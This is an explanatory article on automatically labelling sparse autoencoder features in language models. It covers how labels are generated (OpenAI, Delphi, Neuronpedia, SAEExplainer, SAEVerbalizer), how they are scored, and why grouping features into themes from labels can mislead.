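# Automatic labels for sparse autoencoder features, and how far they can be trusted for grouping features into themes

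## Features, labels and themes: the background

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a neural network that rewrites a language model's internal activity as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Each direction in the dictionary is called a feature. Interpretability researchers, who study how neural networks arrive at their outputs, use SAEs because many features seem to match something a person can recognise, such as a famous bridge or a kind of spelling mistake.

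A feature comes out of training as a string of numbers without a name. To make the dictionary readable, researchers give each feature a label, a short description in ordinary language that a second language model usually writes. People then search the labels, group features that appear to share a subject, and report a theme, such as that the model has "deception" features or a great many features for "legal text". Often they don't look at the features again before reporting the theme.

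*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a critical survey of 138 studies, treats a feature's description as a hypothesis about how the feature behaves. A theme is then a conclusion drawn from many such hypotheses, so any errors in the descriptions carry over to the theme.

### What a sparse autoencoder computes

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer the model holds a vector of numbers for every token, called the activation. Researchers run a large body of text through the model, collect the activations from one place in one layer, and train the SAE to reproduce them. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, the technical paper for Google's open collection of SAEs on its Gemma 3 models, write the two steps as

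$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}})$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Here $x$ is the activation at one token, a vector of $n$ numbers. The first line is the encoder, which turns $x$ into $f(x)$, a vector of $M$ numbers, where $M$ is much larger than $n$. The matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$ has $M$ rows and $n$ columns, $b_{\text{enc}}$ is a vector of $M$ offsets, and $\sigma$ is a function that sets low values to zero. The second line is the decoder, which turns $f(x)$ back into $\hat{x}$, an approximation of the original activation. The matrix $W_{\text{dec}}$ has $n$ rows and $M$ columns, and $b_{\text{dec}}$ is a vector of $n$ offsets.

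Feature $i$ is one of the $M$ entries. Row $i$ of $W_{\text{enc}}$, together with its offset, determines where the feature fires. Column $i$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$, written $d_i$, is the direction that the feature adds to the reconstruction. The $i$-th number in $f(x)$ is the feature's strength at a given token. If row $i$ multiplied by $x$ gives 8.4 and the offset is −0.5, the strength is 7.9 and the decoder adds $7.9\,d_i$ to its sum. If the product at the next token is 0.3, the total is −0.2, which $\sigma$ turns into zero, so the feature does not fire there.

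Nearly all the strengths at any one token are zero. SAEs achieve this with different choices of $\sigma$. ReLU replaces negative values with zero, TopK keeps only the $K$ largest values at each token, and JumpReLU sets to zero everything below a threshold that training fits separately for each feature. The training loss also puts a price on firing. McDougall and colleagues start from

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert f(x) \rVert_0$$

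in which the first term is the squared error of the reconstruction, $\lVert f(x) \rVert_0$ is the number of features that fire, and $\lambda$ is the price of each. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, an influential early paper from Anthropic, used the sum of the strengths in place of the count. The Gemma Scope 2 dictionaries range from about 16,000 features to about a million, with targets of 10 to 150 firing at a time.

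Training with this loss lowers the error and the number of firing features, but the loss doesn't measure whether the resulting directions match human concepts. For this reason, McDougall and colleagues call the dictionary entries "latents" and keep "feature" for the concepts that the language model itself may represent. Bricken and colleagues use "feature" for the dictionary entry, as does most of the literature on labels. In that sense, a feature belongs to one SAE, which has its own size, penalty and place in the model. Another SAE trained on the same model will have a different list of features.

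### A feature and its label: an invented example

Imagine a feature that fires at the commas in bold below and at no other token in these three snippets.

| Snippet | Strength at the comma |
|---|---|
| If the tenant fails to pay**,** the landlord may end the lease. | 7.9 |
| Should the goods arrive damaged**,** the buyer may refuse them. | 7.1 |
| Where the owner leaves no will**,** the estate passes to the spouse. | 6.4 |

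Label: "commas in legal text".

A feature's activating examples are the snippets in which it fires, and its top examples are the ones in which it fires most strongly. Both come from searching a body of text called the example corpus.

The label is reasonable, but "legal conditions", "the comma after an opening clause" and "the point where a legal consequence begins" fit the three snippets equally well. "The comma after an opening clause" is a surface label, which names punctuation, a word fragment, a word class or formatting. "Legal conditions" is a content label, which names a topic or a meaning. Anyone who sorts features by label would put this feature under punctuation with the surface label and under law with the content label, although its snippets and strengths are the same.

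### Polysemanticity, splitting and absorption

Researchers could skip the SAE and label the language model's own neurons, the individual units inside its layers. Many chose not to because a single neuron can respond to several seemingly unrelated things, a property called polysemanticity. Bricken and colleagues describe a neuron in a small language model that fires on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to ask for a web page) and Korean text, a mixture that no short label covers. The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of neurons. If this is right, a dictionary with more entries than there are neurons might separate the concepts, which is the reason for making $M$ so large.

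That diagnosis is now disputed. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that most neurons in modern language models have one main job and that researchers, Cammarata included, misread the best-known early examples. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, find that neurons look much less mixed when one considers what they add to the model's output as well as what makes them fire. They also note that few current tools work with neurons, so the dispute has not yet made SAE labels obsolete. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, remark that whether a unit counts as polysemantic can depend on what one takes to be a single concept. This also applies to dictionary features, and anyone who groups them into themes has to decide how broad a single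 concept can be.

One problem with SAE features is feature splitting, in which one concept is spread over several features, and over more of them as the dictionary grows. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024), which applied SAEs to Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, gives the example of a "San Francisco" feature. It is a single feature in a dictionary of about one million entries, but splits into two in a dictionary of four million and eleven in one of 34 million.

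A split can be harmless if each piece has a clear meaning. It can also leave a gap. *Tree SAE* (2026), for example, describes dictionaries with a feature for commas and another for question marks but none for punctuation marks in general. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DECODE*, describe a worse problem they call incoherent splitting, where two features divide a category such as mathematical terms between them with no discernible pattern. Each feature looks sensible on its own, so the problem shows only when someone compares the two.

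Feature absorption is harder to notice. A feature appears to track a concept but fails to fire in some arbitrary cases, which another feature covers. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024), which coined the term, describes a "starts with S" feature that does not fire on the word "short". A separate "short" feature fires instead and supplies the information about the first letter.

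The sparsity penalty causes this. Suppose the model represents "starts with S" and "short" by orthogonal unit directions $p$ and $c$. The word "short" always starts with S, so its activation contains $p + c$. An SAE with one feature for each direction needs both to fire, for a penalty of $2\lambda$. But if the "short" feature points along $p + c$ instead, it reproduces the activation perfectly, the "starts with S" feature can stay inactive on this word, and the penalty falls to $\lambda$. The older penalty on summed strengths also falls, but only from $2\lambda$ to about $1.41\lambda$, because a single unit direction needs a strength of $\sqrt{2}$ to produce $p + c$. The same reasoning applies wherever a specific concept always brings a general one with it, as "perjury" brings "law". A general feature may therefore fail to fire in the cases where a reader of its label would most expect it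 to.

### Why a language model writes the labels

For a few dozen features, people read the snippets and name the pattern themselves. But dictionaries commonly hold between 16,384 and 262,144 features. At two minutes per feature, labeling the smaller number would take about fourteen weeks of full-time work, and the larger more than four years. A project may also need several dictionaries. McDougall and colleagues, for example, train SAEs at three places in every layer of each model they cover.

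Researchers therefore give the task to an explainer, a language model that receives evidence about a feature, typically some of its activating examples, and writes the label. A scorer, also a language model, then tests the label by using it to predict where the feature fires. Kim and colleagues criticize this arrangement because language models both write and judge the labels, and there is no answer key for checking the labels or the judgments. People still inspect samples, typically of around a hundred features, which may give a fair idea of how good the labels are on average but little assurance about, say, thirty particular features that someone has grouped under "deception".

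### From labels to themes: five assumptions

The step from a list of labels to a claim about the model rests on five assumptions, which the later sections test.

1. The examples shown represent the feature.
2. The label describes those examples correctly.
3. The wording names what the feature tracks, and not merely where it fires.
4. Similar labels mean related features.
5. The number of features in a group says something about the model.

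The invented comma feature can go wrong at every one of them. Suppose it also fires, at a strength of about 2, on "If the dough feels sticky, add flour" and thousands of similar sentences. The legal snippets are then only the strongest examples of a feature for conditions in general, and an explainer given only top examples cannot detect this. Absorption causes the opposite error, where the feature fails to fire on texts where it should. A list of texts on which it fires leaves these out. To find them, one has to collect texts that fit the label and measure the proportion on which the feature fires, which is called its sensitivity.

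Even a fair sample of snippets can be described badly. "Legal text" is broader than the three snippets warrant, since each of them states a condition and its consequence. A comma in a plain list from a legal text ("the tenant, the landlord and the agent") would help test the label. If the feature doesn't fire on that comma, the label is too broad. Lamsiyah and colleagues consider support for a label weak if it rests only on selected activating examples. They consider it moderate if the label predicts firing on unseen texts, both those that should activate the feature and those that should not, and stronger if the predictions also hold for near misses like the list of parties.

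The word "commas" in the label raises a different problem. When the model reaches the comma, it has already processed "If the tenant fails to pay", so the activation there can carry information about the whole clause and what is likely to come next. The feature may fire at the comma only because that information is available there. Bricken and colleagues describe a feature that fires most strongly on the word "the" in mathematical prose and raises the probability of nouns such as "denominator". The label "the word 'the'" would fit most of its top examples but omit both the mathematical context and the effect on the next word.

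Grouping features into themes requires comparing them. The labels "commas in legal text" and "commas in legal citations" share most of their words, so any search by wording would put them together, but the two features might never fire in the same document. Features can also be compared without their labels, by the angle between their directions $d_i$ and $d_j$, the tokens on which both fire, and the effect of each on the model's output. Kim and colleagues, for instance, take a small angle between two directions as a sign of possible splitting. A theme built from labels alone uses none of this information and can miss related features whose labels differ, such as a feature for "remedies for breach of contract" that fires just after one of the comma features does.

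Finally, the number of features for a topic can change while the model stays the same, as when "San Francisco" went from one feature to eleven. Finding forty features for law and ten for medicine therefore may not reflect a difference in the model. Percentages also depend on the text used to measure activations, and depend heavily on whether they include features that did not fire. In the largest dictionary of Templeton and colleagues, about 65% of the 34 million features did not fire in a sample of ten million tokens. A concept may also be represented without a feature of its own. For example, a feature for large cities that are not capitals and another for places in New York State would together pick out New York City.

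Even if the count is right and a model does have many features concerned with lying, that doesn't show that the model lies. Templeton and colleagues report features for deception and power-seeking in Claude 3 Sonnet, but they warn against reading much into the existence of these features, because a model can know about lies without being able to lie, and may not lie even if it can.

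## How a label is generated and published

Before an explainer writes a label, someone chooses which texts to search, how long the snippets are, which firing strengths they cover and how the prompt marks the tokens where the feature fires. Each choice discards information, and the label doesn't show what was left out. Many of these choices come from a method that OpenAI published for neurons in 2023, before anyone had labeled SAE features in large numbers.

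### The OpenAI method of 2023

In *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), OpenAI used GPT-4 to label all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2, an older and much smaller model. The prompt gave GPT-4 text snippets on which a neuron fired, split into tokens, with the neuron's activation beside each token. The invented comma feature from the previous section would appear as "If" with 0, "the" with 0, "tenant" with 0 and so on, until a comma with 7.9. GPT-4 then wrote a short description of the pattern. In a separate step, it predicted the activations from the description alone, and the label was scored by how closely these predictions matched the true activations.

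The vast majority of the labels scored poorly. Over 1,000 neurons, roughly one in 300, had a label that scored at least 0.8, where 1 is a perfect match. OpenAI also noted that the labels describe only the text on which a neuron fires, not what its firing does. A neuron that fires on periods might make a capital letter more likely in the next word, or it might count sentences, and "periods" would be a fair label in both cases.

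### From corpus to label in Delphi

EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, adapted this method to SAE features in 2024 and released the code, which became the Delphi library. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2025) describes the steps.

The first step is to run a corpus through the language model. Delphi uses ten million tokens from RedPajama-v2, a public text collection, in passages of 256 tokens. A feature that responds to rare material, or to something that takes a thousand tokens to develop, may rarely fire in such a sample. In one SAE with about 131,000 features for Google's Gemma 2 9B, 15% of the features never fired and 30% fired no more than 200 times. With passages of 1,024 tokens, the length used to train that SAE, only 5% never fired. With the Pile, a public corpus closer to the SAE's training text, only 1%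 never fired, even with 256-token passages. The choice of sample alone can therefore leave a feature without a label, or with one based on a handful of snippets.

The pipeline then stores where each feature fires and how strongly, but not how the feature affects the model's output. Paulo and colleagues found a feature in Gemma 2 9B that makes the model produce words related to reputation. The texts on which it fires share no simple pattern, so an explainer that receives only those texts has little information on which to base a label.

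For each feature, Delphi selects 40 activating examples of 32 tokens each, or 1,280 tokens out of ten million. Snippets this short cannot show patterns that span longer passages, and Paulo and colleagues leave such features to later work. Using only the strongest examples produces concise, specific labels that predict the feature's weaker activations poorly. Sampling evenly from each tenth of the activations, ranked by strength, gave better predictions on average. The resulting labels cover more of the feature but can be too broad to mean much.

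Next, Delphi puts double angle brackets around the tokens the feature fires on and lists their activations after the snippet. A feature for idioms might yield "he was <<over the moon>> to find". In a July 2024 post on an early version of the pipeline, EleutherAI contrasts this format with OpenAI's prompt, which put each token on its own line, followed by a tab and its activation. OpenAI's format keeps every activation but breaks up the sentence. Delphi's reads like ordinary text, but an optional threshold leaves the weaker tokens in a snippet unmarked, so they look the same as tokens the feature didn't fire on.

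The explainer, Llama 3.1 70B in the main experiments, then receives the marked snippets with instructions to describe concisely what they have in common. It may ignore examples it finds uninformative, which helps make the label readable but tends to leave out exceptions. Asking Llama to reason step by step first did not noticeably improve the labels, and in EleutherAI's earlier tests it made them vaguer. Using a larger explainer helped up to a point, but labels from Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about the same as those from Llama 3.1 70B, and both were similar to labels written by a person.

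The stored label is a sentence or two long. Paulo and colleagues show the whole process for one real feature, whose activating examples include "will return to about its", "a return of responsibility", "want to quickly circle back" and "were forced to retreat". The label begins "Prepositions and verbs denoting directional movement or change", followed by a statement that these often indicate a return or reversal. To a reader of the snippets, the obvious common element is going back, but this appears in the label only after two word classes and a broader idea of movement. Anyone who sorts features by the opening words of their labels would therefore put this one under grammar.

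EleutherAI's post has a more drastic case, from a small language model called Pythia. One feature fired on function words and punctuation marks that seemed to have nothing in common, and the explainer's first notes contained little else. The researchers had also supplied the feature's top logits, the next tokens that the feature makes most likely. To find them, one multiplies the feature's direction by the model's unembedding matrix $W_U$, which converts an activation into one score for every token in the vocabulary:

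$$\text{logits}_i = W_U\,d_i$$

The highest-scoring words were "her", "she", "herself" and similar words, and the explainer changed its description to include pronouns for a female subject. With the snippets alone, the feature would probably have received a surface label about function words and punctuation. However, giving the explainer extra information did not significantly raise EleutherAI's scores on average. Those scores measure only whether a label predicts where a feature fires, so an improvement like this one could hardly raise them.

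In the same post, EleutherAI estimated that labeling 1.5 million GPT-2 features would cost about $1,300 with Llama 3.1 or $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with roughly $200,000 by earlier methods. Much of the saving came from cheaper scoring. At July 2024 prices, Claude 3.5 Sonnet could write a million labels for $3,400. Scoring them with OpenAI's method, which makes a prediction for every token, would have cost another $96,000, compared with $2,540 for EleutherAI's simpler tests. Paulo and colleagues estimated that writing labels with Llama 3.1 70B, without scoring them, costs $200 per million features. At that rate, labeling a dictionary of 16,384 features costs about $3, so cost is little obstacle to relabeling it whenever a new prompt or explainer becomes available.

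### Neuronpedia's methods

Neuronpedia, a website where each feature has its own page, is the main public directory of labels. It began as a game in which visitors wrote the labels. The game collected over 10,000 of them, half of which scored higher than GPT-4's, but the site dropped it in early 2024 to serve researchers instead. Users can now search across 50 million features and other vectors. They can enter a text to see which features fire on it, or a phrase to find the features whose labels are closest in meaning. Searching by phrase is the quickest way to assemble a theme, but it compares the phrase only with the labels.

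The labels come from several methods. Neuronpedia's *oai_token-act-pair* is OpenAI's method, adapted to newer explainers. *eleuther_acts_top20* comes from EleutherAI's work and seems from its name to use the top twenty examples. Neuronpedia designed three more. *np_max-act* requires very short labels and gives the explainer a window of 24 tokens around the point where the feature fires most strongly. *np_max-act-logits* also provides the top logits. *np_acts-logits-general* provides similar evidence with fewer instructions and relies more on the explainer's intelligence.

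| Method | Evidence in the prompt | A published label |
|---|---|---|
| oai_token-act-pair | Each token with its activation | "names of places or locations" |
| eleuther_acts_top20 | Top examples | "The suffix '-ers' attached to nouns", plus two sentences of detail |
| np_max-act | 24 tokens around each peak; the peak tokens | "exclamation mark" |
| np_max-act-logits | The same, plus the token after each peak and ten top logits | "say 8" |
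| np_acts-logits-general | 24 tokens around each peak; the peak tokens; ten top logits | "browser developer tools" |

Lin (2025) explains in *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method* why Neuronpedia moved away from the OpenAI method. The examples come from transcoders, which are closely related to SAEs and predict a model component's output from its input. The old method labeled one Gemma 2 2B feature "citation numbers", even with Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the explainer. The new method also lists the token that follows each peak. For this feature that token was always "8", so the new label is "say 8". The top logits didn't help here because they were unrelated to the number. Another feature's old label was a mixture of locations, political words and code. The new label is "cities", because the top logits were all cities.

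Short labels also have drawbacks. Lin concedes that a method that works largely from lists of tokens may miss subtler patterns in longer texts, though Neuronpedia had not found a case of this at the time. Brevity also forces the explainer to choose one aspect of the evidence over another. For a feature in the first layer of Gemma 2 2B, with the snippet "study population was non-consecutively included", np_max-act-logits produced the surface label "con" with Gemini 2.0 Flash and the content label "science/tech" with GPT-4.1 nano. If features were grouped by theme, the choice of explainer alone would decide whether this one counts towards science.

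The default labels have long come from GPT-4o-mini, and many of the more recent ones come from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, both small, inexpensive models. Some of their failures are published unfiltered. One label under `np_acts-logits-general` consists of several hundred words of the explainer's reasoning, which breaks off in the middle with "Let's reconsider". `np_token-act-pair-logits`, a May 2025 variant of the OpenAI method that adds top logits, has produced labels such as "unclear" and "seemingly random tokens in running text". It also gave the label "code" to a feature whose displayed snippet is about a scientific discovery in Southeast Asia. Readers can tell that an "unclear" label is uninformative, but the wrong "code" label looks the same as a correct one, and a search for programming features would return this feature too.

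### What a feature page reveals

The Neuronpedia page for a Gemma 2 2B feature labeled "explains" gives more information than the label alone. It lists the method (np_max-act), the explainer (Gemini 2.0 Flash) and the example corpus (16,384 passages of 128 tokens from the Pile). It also shows that the feature makes "what", "how" and "that" more likely, all of which commonly follow "explains", and that the token it suppresses most is "explains" itself. This fits a feature that fires on the verb and promotes words that begin the next clause. But np_max-act leaves the logits out of the explainer's prompt, so the label describes only the verb the feature fires on.

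The page also gives a density of 0.742%, the share of tokens on which the feature fires. That is one token in 135, or about 15,600 of the two million tokens in the sample. The word "explains" is much less common than that in ordinary text, so the feature must also fire on many other tokens, presumably more weakly. The page has no examples to show which tokens these are, only the notice "No Known Activations", so the density is the only sign on the page that the label is too narrow.

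Most feature pages also identify the example corpus, which varies widely in source and size. On Neuronpedia, a page for the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 lists 24,576 passages of 128 tokens from the Pile, and a page for Llama 3.1 8B lists the same number and length from SlimPajama, another public collection. For one dictionary of Gemma 3 27B, Neuronpedia used 238,145 passages of 512 tokens, nearly 40 times as much text. Identical labels from different dictionaries can therefore be based on very different evidence.

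The same Gemma 3 page has two labels for a single feature. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, with np_acts-logits-general, produced "asking for reasons and explanations". A user requested the other from GPT-5 mini with the OpenAI method, and it is about replies rather than questions, describing an assistant's remarks about its own answers, such as "I will" and "Here are". Other pairs of labels are more alike. For a feature in Llama 3.3 70B, Neuronpedia has "how questions" from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and a longer label from GPT-5 about questions that ask how something works.

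The page doesn't show which of the two Gemma 3 labels came first. Each label lists its method and explainer, and sometimes the account that requested it, but no date. A Gemma 2 9B page on Neuronpedia also has two undated labels, one that an automated account requested from GPT-4o-mini and one from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Users can add labels at any time, and Neuronpedia can change which label appears by default, as it did for ten layers of Gemma 2 2B transcoders when np_max-act-logits was released. A theme built from the site's labels one month may therefore not be reproducible the next unless its author has kept a copy of the labels, which Neuronpedia's bulk exports make easy.

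### Explainers trained on feature directions

All of these methods infer a label from text. In 2026 two research groups trained language models to write the label from the feature's direction $d_i$ alone. Both groups used labels from Neuronpedia as training data.

He, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SAEExplainer*, start with a copy of the model that the SAE belongs to, in the version trained to follow instructions. The prompt asks for a description of a feature and contains a placeholder token. Early in the model, at the position of the placeholder, the researchers add the feature's direction to the activation $h$, scaled to the same length as $h$:

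$$h' = h + \frac{\lVert h \rVert}{\lVert d_i \rVert}\,d_i$$

The explainer first learns to reproduce Neuronpedia's default labels. It then writes six candidate labels for each of several thousand new features. For each candidate, another language model writes four short texts that fit the label, and the original model processes them. The candidate's score is the feature's highest activation on any of the four texts. Further training teaches the explainer to favor the best candidate over a plausible-sounding one that scored clearly lower. The whole procedure runs twice.

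He and colleagues tested the result on 300 features from each of two layers in three models, using only features that the explainer had not trained on. A language model wrote ten sentences from each label, and a sentence counted as a success if it made the feature fire at more than half of the feature's recorded maximum. The table gives the percentage of successes. The middle columns cover labels that stronger explainers wrote through Neuronpedia.

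| Model and layer | Neuronpedia default | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | SAEExplainer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 20 | 21.0 | 38.9 | 40.0 | 46.1 |
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 31 | 27.8 | 49.3 | 49.4 | 54.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 15 | 33.9 | 54.5 | 55.7 | 58.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 25 | 27.9 | 46.7 | 49.7 | 52.3 |
| Gemma 2 27B, layer 10 | 37.6 | 35.3 | 44.4 | 53.6 |
| Gemma 2 27B, layer 22 | 16.2 | 18.6 | 18.8 | 26.6 |

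SAEExplainer comes first in every row, but for the two smaller models, a better explainer alone gives most of the improvement over the default labels. The test also closely resembles the training, because both reward a label for leading to texts on which the feature fires strongly, although He and colleagues used different prompts for the two. A label can score well by naming one narrow trigger and leaving out the rest of what the feature responds to. He and colleagues saw a similar problem when they raised the number of candidates from two to ten. Success on the sentence test went up, but the labels became worse at describing the feature's effect on the model's output.

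A small test with people is less open to this objection. Three annotators read a label and chose which of two similar texts made the feature fire. Guessing would give 25 correct answers out of 50 features. The annotators averaged 43.7 with SAEExplainer's labels, 40.7 with Claude's and 31.0 with Neuronpedia's default ones.

In one of the paper's examples, GPT-5 labelled a feature in Llama 3.1 8B as "third-person singular present-tense verbs ending in '-s'", but a sentence full of such verbs did not activate the feature. SAEExplainer instead labelled it as film titles containing the word "Hates", and a sentence with three invented titles of this kind raised the feature's activation to four times its recorded maximum. GPT-5's surface label was true of the word "Hates" but would have put the feature in the wrong group.

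Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SAEVerbalizer*, also insert the direction into a prompt, but they train the explainer purely by imitation. The quality of the Neuronpedia labels therefore mattered, so they first read 200 random features from one layer of Gemma 3 27B, in the same dictionary as the feature with the two conflicting labels. For 155 of them, the top examples showed no coherent pattern. Of the other 45, the label was accurate for 23 (11.5% of the sample) and inaccurate for 22. This is one team's judgment of one dictionary, and another layer might do better. Still, a better explainer could have fixed at most 22 of the 177 failures in this dictionary, because the other 155 features had no coherent pattern to describe.

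Meng and colleagues therefore used a language model to filter out features with inconsistent examples or poor labels, and trained on up to 48,000 of the rest. A language model judge then compared the new labels for unseen features with Neuronpedia's. In the best setting, the labels agreed for 52% of features that met the training standard and 56% of those that met a stricter one. Agreement reached 80.5% for a group of strictly filtered features from the start of the dictionary, where good labels were more common. The results depended heavily on model size and layer. In a late layer of the one-billion-parameter Gemma 3, agreement was between 4% and 11%.

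These percentages measure agreement with an existing label, which Meng and colleagues distinguish from correctness. The judge was also lenient, accepting labels that were broader or narrower than the reference, or only strongly associated with it. The figures don't apply to a whole dictionary, because the filter had removed the incoherent features. The method's main advantage is speed. Once trained, the explainer needs no corpus, and the 27-billion-parameter version also worked on a second dictionary from the same layer without further training.

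In a few cases, the label generated from the direction was plainer than the one generated from the snippets. Neuronpedia labeled one feature "lasting, enduring, eternal states", while SAEVerbalizer produced "forever". The top examples all peaked on the word "forever", in varied contexts. Neuronpedia's content label therefore went beyond the evidence, which is the opposite of the mistake with "Hates".

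### Labels from natural language autoencoders

A third approach borrows a tool built for a different purpose. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes pairs of language models trained at Anthropic. One model, the verbalizer, turns an activation into a passage of English. The other, the reconstructor, tries to recover the activation from that passage alone, and training rewards the pair for a close match. This objective doesn't require the English to make sense, so the researchers keep it readable by first training both models on summaries of text and then penalizing large departures from that starting point.

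The tool is meant for whole activations and does not involve an SAE. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) notes that people label SAE features after training, whereas the tool's description itself carries the information from one model to the other. Lin and Chanin (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders*, a post on Neuronpedia's blog, tried giving the verbalizer a single SAE direction instead of an activation. For some features of Gemma 3 27B, it returned what they call "passable" explanations, which matched the top examples and sometimes the existing label.

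They stress that the trial was informal and that they don't know why the method works when it does. They report no success rate. The method is attractive because a verbalizer is cheaper to run than a frontier model and removes many of the choices described above, such as which snippets to show and how to phrase the request. One reason for caution is that the verbalizer was trained on complete activations, which typically combine many features, so a single direction is an unfamiliar input.

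Verbalizers also make things up, even on the activations they were trained for. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the errors are usually in the details, while the general subject is right. For example, a verbalizer given a text about a historical dynasty may name a king whom the text never mentions. An error like this in a label could put a feature for royal history into a theme about one monarch, and only the activating examples would reveal the mistake.

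## What a label's score measures and how repeatable it is

A label's score measures how well a scorer can use the label to predict where the feature fires. Paulo and colleagues suggest using such scores to filter out bad labels, which works only if good labels tend to score higher than bad ones.

### Five ways to score a label

Simulation is the test from OpenAI's 2023 work on neurons, in which the scorer predicts the activation at every token. The score is the Pearson correlation between the predictions $\hat{a}_t$ and the true activations $a_t$ over all tokens $t$ in the test texts:

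$$r = \frac{\sum_t (a_t - \bar{a})(\hat{a}_t - \bar{\hat{a}})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t - \bar{a})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t (\hat{a}_t - \bar{\hat{a}})^2}}$$

A bar denotes an average. A score of 1 is a perfect match, and 0 is no better than chance. For the label "commas in legal text" to score well, the scorer would need to predict a high value at the right comma and low values everywhere else.

Detection is a simpler task because the scorer doesn't have to find the token on which the feature fires. The scorer receives the label and several unmarked snippets, five at a time in Delphi, and answers yes or no to whether the feature fires in each one.

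Fuzzing uses the same yes-or-no format, but each snippet has marks around certain tokens. The marks surround the tokens where the feature fired in activating snippets, and arbitrary tokens in the others. The scorer judges whether every marked token fits the label.

For both tests, one can report balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on the two kinds of snippet:

$$\text{BA} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\text{activating snippets accepted}}{\text{all activating snippets}} + \frac{\text{other snippets rejected}}{\text{all other snippets}}\right)$$

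Many papers instead report the AUC, the probability that a random activating snippet gets a higher rating than a random non-activating one, with ties counting as half. If the only ratings are yes and no, the two measures are equal. Guessing gives 0.5 on both.

Embedding scoring replaces the scorer with a small model that turns each text into a vector, so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. It treats the label as a search query, ranks the snippets by their cosine similarity to it, and uses the AUC of that ranking as the score. Paulo and colleagues put the cost at $50 per 100,000 features, compared with $588 for detection with Llama 3.1 70B.

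Purity, which van der Ben, Roch and colleagues use in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026), works in the opposite direction. The scorer rates texts 0, 1 or 2 according to how clearly they express the concept in the label, and the test discards the doubtful 1s. It then ranks the remaining texts by the feature's activation and computes the average precision:

$$\text{AP} = \frac{1}{P}\sum_{k} y_k \cdot \text{precision}(k)$$

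Here $y_k$ is 1 if the $k$-th text expresses the concept and 0 if it doesn't, $P$ is the number of texts that express it, and precision($k$) is the fraction of the first $k$ texts that express it. If the first and third of three texts express the concept, the score is $(1 + 2/3)/2$, or about 0.83. A high score means that the feature's strongest activations fall on texts that fit the label.

The same label can do well on one test and badly on another. Paulo and colleagues describe a feature in Gemma 2 9B that fires on words such as "is" in "this is technically correct syntax". Its label, about verbs that link a subject to additional information, scored 0.90 on fuzzing and 0.43 on detection. The label was good enough for judging a marked verb, but too vague for identifying which sentences activate the feature. Another label, for web addresses containing query parameters, scored 0.97 on fuzzing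 and 0.19 on simulation, because the scorer could recognise an address but not predict which part of it the feature fired on.

Across 800 labels, simulation scores had a rank correlation of 0.75 with fuzzing scores, 0.44 with detection scores, and 0.28 with embedding scores. Keeping only high-scoring labels would therefore produce a different list for each score. A label that names only common words, without their context, can easily pass fuzzing, so a list based on fuzzing alone may include many features whose labels omit the context.

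### A worked detection score

Suppose a scorer has to judge "commas in legal text" on ten snippets that activate the feature and ten that don't. It accepts eight of the first ten and rejects nine of the second:

$$\text{BA} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{8}{10} + \frac{9}{10}\right) = 0.85$$

Ordinary accuracy is also 0.85 here because the two groups are the same size. In fuzzing runs stored on Neuronpedia, a feature typically has twenty activating snippets and five others. A scorer that always answered yes would have an ordinary accuracy of 0.80 on these, but a balanced accuracy of 0.50.

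A test with twenty snippets is also imprecise. At these success rates, the standard error is about 0.08, so a second sample could easily give 0.77 or 0.93. The standard error falls to 0.025 with 100 snippets of each kind, which Paulo and colleagues use for their comparisons.

A label can score 0.85 even if the feature fires on fewer than 1% of the texts that the scorer judges to fit it, because activating snippets are much more common in the test than in ordinary text. If this feature fires in one snippet out of a thousand, then 100,000 snippets contain 100 activating ones, and the scorer would accept 80 of them. It would also accept a tenth of the other 99,900, or 9,990. Only 80 of the 10,070 accepted snippets, about 0.8%, would activate the feature.

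The choice of the ten non-activating snippets matters even more. If they are random web text, such as recipes, match reports and product descriptions, the label "legal text" might be enough for the scorer to reject them all. The test then can't show whether the feature depends on the commas, or on a condition and its consequence. If the snippets were legal sentences with commas in lists, such as "the tenant, the landlord and the agent", the scorer would probably accept all ten under the label "commas in legal text". The score would then drop from 0.85 to 0.40, although the label and the feature hadn't changed.

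Paulo and colleagues acknowledge that, with random non-activating snippets, the test can't show whether a feature fires on a token in general or only in a certain context. They propose taking harder snippets from features that point in a similar direction, and cite earlier findings that many labels are too imprecise to tell such features apart. The usual test hardly measures these finer distinctions, which anyone sorting features into themes needs.

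### Repeating the score

A score is reliable if repeating the test gives the same result, and valid if it tracks whether the label is correct. A reliable score can still be invalid, for instance if the scorer can pass the test using a cue unrelated to the label. An unreliable score is of little use for judging individual labels, whatever it measures on average.

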